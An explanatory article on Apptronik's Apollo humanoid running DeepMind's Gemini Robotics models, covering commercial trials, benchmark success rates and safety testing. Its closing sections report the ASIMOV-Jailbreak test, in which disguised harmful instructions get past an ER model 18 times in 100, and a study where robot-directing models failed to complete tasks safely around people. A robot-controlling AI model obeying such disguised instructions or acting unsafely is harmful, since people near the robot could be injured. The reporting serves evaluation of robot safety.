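Where the hardware is made may also matter. The Next Web, citing Axios, reported in July 2026 that the United States was acting to block new sales of Chinese-made robots on security grounds. Chinese factories build many of the machines that could run Google's software. Cardenas wants to build more of Apptronik's supply chain in the United States, which would help him against Chinese makers but not against Boston Dynamics or Figure.

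Apptronik's customers are another possible advantage, since Google can't give them to another partner along with its AI model. GXO's November 2026 agreement is for what Robotics & Automation News calls Robotics-as-a-Service, in which a customer pays to use robots instead of buying them. Apptronik would learn a great deal from running up to 1,000 Apollos in warehouses. But GXO will expand only if the trials succeed, and a company that rents its robots can switch to another maker more easily than one that owns them.

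## What Gemini Robotics has done on Apollo robots

Whether GXO's trials succeed will depend a good deal on how reliably Gemini Robotics controls Apollo. Since March 2025, DeepMind has released four versions of its VLA, the model that produces the robot's movements, and has run all of them on Apollo. The 2025 results are mostly demonstrations without scores. The 2026 results include percentages, but DeepMind measured them itself and didn't report the number of attempts behind the best figure, which came from Mercedes-Benz production lines.

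### Demonstrations in 2025

Apollo packed a lunch bag in March 2025, which showed that the first model could operate five-fingered hands but not how often it would succeed. *Gemini Robotics* reports an average success rate of 63 percent for a different robot to which the model was adapted in the same way, a two-armed Franka with simple grippers.

With version 1.5, in September 2025, Apollo could pick up objects that were not in its training data and put them into containers that were also new to it. It could work on surfaces at unfamiliar heights and adjust its grip to suit the object without engineers specifying how. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* explains that a humanoid is harder to control than ALOHA 2 or the Franka because it has more joints and fingers to coordinate and often has to move to see all of its workspace. DeepMind described these results as qualitative, and it gave examples of success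 without reporting how many attempts failed.

### Skills learned on another robot

The more important result from version 1.5 was cross-embodiment transfer, in which one type of robot uses a skill learned on another. A recording from ALOHA 2 captures how particular joints and two pincers moved. Apollo has different arms and five fingers on each hand, so the same commands wouldn't work on it. DeepMind had first addressed this by training a specialist model for Apollo. It then trained version 1.5 on several types of robot together, using a method it calls motion transfer.

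To test for transfer, engineers can choose a task that appears in the training data only with ALOHA 2, then ask Apollo to do it. Parada (2025), in *Gemini Robotics 1.5 brings AI agents into the physical world*, wrote that such tasks "just work" on Apollo and on the Franka, and that skills also transferred in the other direction. The test doesn't fully support that phrase, because DeepMind scored the transfer experiments by progress through the task. If Apollo opened a drawer and then dropped the object it was supposed to put inside, the attempt would earn partial credit, but a factory would count it as a failure.

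Even partial transfer helps Apptronik, because DeepMind already has many ALOHA 2 demonstrations and Apptronik doesn't have to repeat all of them on a humanoid. But the same model can also transfer skills recorded on Apollo at Robot Park to Atlas or one of Agile's robots. The result is some evidence against Adcock's doubts about borrowed data, although he was mainly criticizing recordings of people. ALOHA 2 is at least a two-armed robot, and its recordings include the commands that moved its arms.

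### Control of the whole body

When Gemini Robotics 2 took control of Apollo's legs in July 2026, it also had to keep the robot balanced, because reaching moves a robot's centre of gravity. A humanoid reaching for a low shelf has to bend its knees or step as its arm extends, or it will fall. According to DeepMind's product page for Gemini Robotics 2.5, the current model balances the body throughout the movement, so the robot can step, squat and bend instead of reaching from a fixed position.

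DeepMind published success rates for Apollo 2 with two makes of robotic hand, Inspire and SharpaWave. The SharpaWave has five fingers and 22 degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving. One trained version of the model controlled every set-up, including a Franka robot with two-fingered grippers. The following figures come from humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, which took them from DeepMind's charts.

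| Robot | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 2, Inspire hands | Pick up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| Apollo 2, Inspire hands | Pick up from a table | 68.4% |
| Apollo 2, Inspire hands | Pick up from the floor | 45.7% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Tie a rubbish bag | 44% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Seal a ziplock bag | 40% |
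| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Use a dustpan | 32% |
| Franka Duo, grippers | Precise insertion | 89.6% |
| Franka Duo, grippers | Sort tools into kits | 78.9% |
| Franka Duo, grippers | General pick and place | 74.2% |

Apollo 2 failed more than half the time when it had to pick something up from the floor, the task that requires the most bending and balance. The gap between screwing in a light bulb and unscrewing one is even wider, probably because the robot has to line up the thread before screwing a bulb in, while a bulb already in its socket stays aligned as it turns. The robot failed three attempts out of five with the ziplock bag, which featured in DeepMind's announcement.

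The Franka did better with its simple grippers, which gives some support to Hausman's view that robots are not limited by a lack of complex hands. The comparison is loose because the tasks differed, and nobody has shown that a two-fingered gripper could tie the rubbish bag more often. DeepMind acknowledged that tasks requiring several fingers remained difficult and that its robots needed to move faster.

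All five SharpaWave percentages are multiples of four, which suggests that the robot tried each task 25 times. If so, it screwed in a bulb in nine of 25 attempts, and its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 55 percent. That is enough to show that the robot was unreliable at this task, but too few attempts to estimate its success rate precisely.

### The trial at Mercedes-Benz

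DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November 2026 after testing it on more than 200 tasks, such as serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquid with a pipette. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese report on the launch, success rates in these laboratory tests rose by 30 to 100 percent over the earlier model, depending on the type of task, and the robots worked 20 to 30 percent faster. These gains are relative, so a 100 percent improvement on Apollo's 36 percent success rate for screwing in a bulb would bring it to 72 percent.

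Some individual tasks improved much more. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that success rates rose from 0 to 93 percent for closing a toolbox lid, from 29 to 75 percent for taking down a hanging cup, and from 0 to 52 percent for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan with a brush. The starting point for sweeping doesn't match the 32 percent that Apollo 2 had scored with a dustpan in July, so DeepMind presumably used a different robot or a different version of the task. The gains are good evidence about the model, but they may not have been measured on Apollo.

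The Mercedes-Benz trial used Apollo 2 on working production lines at Kecskemét in Hungary and Sindelfingen in Germany. The job was kitting, which means collecting the parts workers will need and arranging them in order of use. Apollo 2 took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and put them into containers in the sequence the line required. The ER model tracked the whole job, and the VLA controlled the arms and hands. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that the robots succeeded 96 percent of the time and that the project is still a proof of concept.

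Cardenas said that a few weeks of post-training had improved performance markedly, and that performance fell only slightly when the robots moved to the real Mercedes-Benz line (宋, 2026, *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*). The small drop is encouraging because a factory has changes in light, clutter and wear that a practice site may lack. The short training time is also the best evidence so far for his argument about general AI, since he estimates that an engineer might need 18 months to program a robot to unload a pallet reliably. But he was describing a single task, and the comparison leaves out the years of work that went into the general model.

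The trial tested little of what makes Apollo a humanoid. Sorting brackets mostly uses the arms, hands and vision, and a robot on a fixed mount might do it just as well. This hardly matters to Mercedes-Benz as long as the parts arrive in the right order, but Cardenas's case for a humanoid depends on the same machine going on to do other jobs.

### What 96 percent means on a production line

A robot with a 96 percent success rate would fail 400 times in 10,000 attempts. Cardenas has said that customers who have to rearrange their work for a robot want 99.99 percent, or one failure in 10,000. 智东西 quotes an online commenter who said the remaining 4 percent is what counts on an assembly line.

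Cardenas would answer that Apollo fits into the existing workplace and so can meet a lower standard. How much lower depends on the consequences of a failure. If Apollo fumbles a bracket and picks it up again, the factory loses a few seconds, but if it puts the wrong bracket into the sequence and nobody notices, a worker further down the line reaches for a part that isn't there. A single success rate combines both kinds of mistake, and a factory would want to know how often each one happens.

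The meaning of the 96 percent success rate also depends on what counts as one attempt. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) gives it as the rate for "pick-and-pack operations", which suggests one bracket at a time. If so, and if a container holds ten brackets and failures are independent, the robot would fill a whole container without a mistake about 66 percent of the time (0.96^10). If DeepMind counted complete containers instead, that figure would be 96 percent.

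DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts, the time each one took or the pace of the line, as 凤凰网 noted. The number of attempts greatly affects how reliable the success rate is. If Apollo succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, the 95 percent confidence interval, a standard range of plausible values for the true rate, runs from about 80 to 99 percent. At the low end, Apollo would fail on about one bracket in five. If it succeeded in 960 of 1,000, the interval runs from about 95 to 97 percent, which is narrow enough for Mercedes-Benz to use in planning.

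Even with no failures, Apollo would need about 30,000 attempts to show with 95 percent confidence that it succeeds more than 99.99 percent of the time. At ten seconds per bracket, that is about 83 hours of work. A serious pilot could run that long, so customers can reasonably ask for this kind of evidence before they buy.

Speed also matters, because a robot that sorts perfectly will still hold up production if it works more slowly than the line consumes parts. Mercedes-Benz could put two robots on the job, at twice the cost. A speed gain of 20 to 30 percent would cut a one-minute task to between 46 and 50 seconds. That is useful, but nobody outside the project can tell whether it is enough without knowing the pace of the line.

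### Apollo 2 as a prototype

Apollo 2 is still a prototype, and Cardenas told Koetsier that nearly the whole industry was at the same stage. He said Apollo 3, the planned product, will be "a mature, early product," so even it may have faults.

By that account, the Mercedes-Benz trial succeeded if the two companies learned from it where Apollo 2 fails. Cardenas said the lessons from Apollo 2 had been about making a robot reliable, easy to repair and practical to build in large numbers. For Apollo 3, Apptronik has focused on component costs and reworked the hands and sensors.

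Those changes matter because the VLA's success depends on what the cameras show and how the fingers respond, and the 96 percent figure comes from a robot that Apptronik intends to replace. Cross-embodiment transfer should carry much of the skill over to Apollo 3, since the change is smaller than going from ALOHA 2 to a humanoid and DeepMind has already run one model on two different makes of Apollo hand. Customers will still need new figures from Apollo 3.

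### Tests of the models' safety

A failed grasp is mainly a commercial problem, but it can also be a safety problem when a person is nearby. DeepMind tests how its models handle danger with a family of benchmarks called ASIMOV, which it has expanded with each release. The 2025 edition, ASIMOV-2.0, tested whether models could recognise a risk of injury, obey the limits of a particular robot body, such as the force its hand can safely apply, and notice danger developing in a video. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, every leading model of the time broke such limits in at least 30 percent of cases when it had to consider the robot's body, the physics and the images together. Those models included Gemini 2.5 Pro, which DeepMind has since replaced.

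With Gemini Robotics 2, DeepMind added ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether the ER model, acting as a supervisor, refuses to have the VLA carry out unsafe actions, judges whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when it is unsure. Parada called ER 2 the company's safest robotics model so far at following safety constraints and detecting people. If someone comes too close, the model can call a function that stops the robot safely. Gasgoo reports that version 2.5 also uses reasoning to get around obstacles and people more safely than its predecessor.

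In November 2026, DeepMind open-sourced another test, ASIMOV-Jailbreak. A jailbreak is an attempt to talk a model out of its safety rules, and the test has several hundred prompts that disguise harmful instructions as ordinary requests. DeepMind reported that Gemini 4 Argon, its general model, resisted jailbreaks 99.5 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for ER 2. 凤凰网 presents both figures as scores on ASIMOV-Jailbreak, but EconoTimes says DeepMind did not identify the 99.5 percent figure as one.

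The 82 percent figure is probably more relevant to Apollo, because an ER model directed the robot at Mercedes-Benz, while DeepMind used Argon to generate simulated training data and analyse failed attempts. At that rate, 18 of every 100 disguised requests would get through. That is a modest worry on a kitting line, where few people give the robot new instructions, but would be a serious one in a home.

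*LEASH* (2026), a paper by outside researchers, describes a different weakness. Argon and three other leading models each directed a physical robot through two tasks involving people, and none completed either task safely. The models were more cautious around real people than in simulation, and the researchers concluded that they struggled to balance safety with being useful. The result doesn't transfer directly to Apollo's work at Mercedes-Benz, because the pair of models that ran Apollo there wasn't among the four tested. The researchers also warned that long actions by a VLA are harder to supervise than short ones, which does apply to any system in which an ER model hands whole steps to a VLA.

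### What factory certification requires

All these benchmarks test a model's judgement, but a factory has to establish that a particular machine, with its actual hands, load and surroundings, won't injure the people around it. *ARC* therefore treats ASIMOV as necessary but insufficient. A good score doesn't certify a system or determine what a given robot may do at a given site.

One protective measure in ISO 10218-2, the international standard for industrial robot installations, is to slow the robot as a person approaches and stop it at a minimum distance. A model might do that in a benchmark, but an assessor also needs to know that the stop will work when a camera fails or the model misreads the scene. The assessor therefore looks for safety-rated parts, which engineers have designed and tested to fail safely. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) tested language models directing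 a humanoid and used an ordinary depth camera to measure how near people were. The camera was not safety-rated, so the study's safety rules were designed not to depend on its accuracy.

ER 2's ability to detect people could therefore be a useful extra layer of safety on Apollo, on top of a separate system that works even when the model is wrong. Apptronik can build such a system for a wheeled robot largely from established methods, because the robot usually stays upright when power to its motors is cut, but a legged Apollo that loses power can fall on the person it stopped for.
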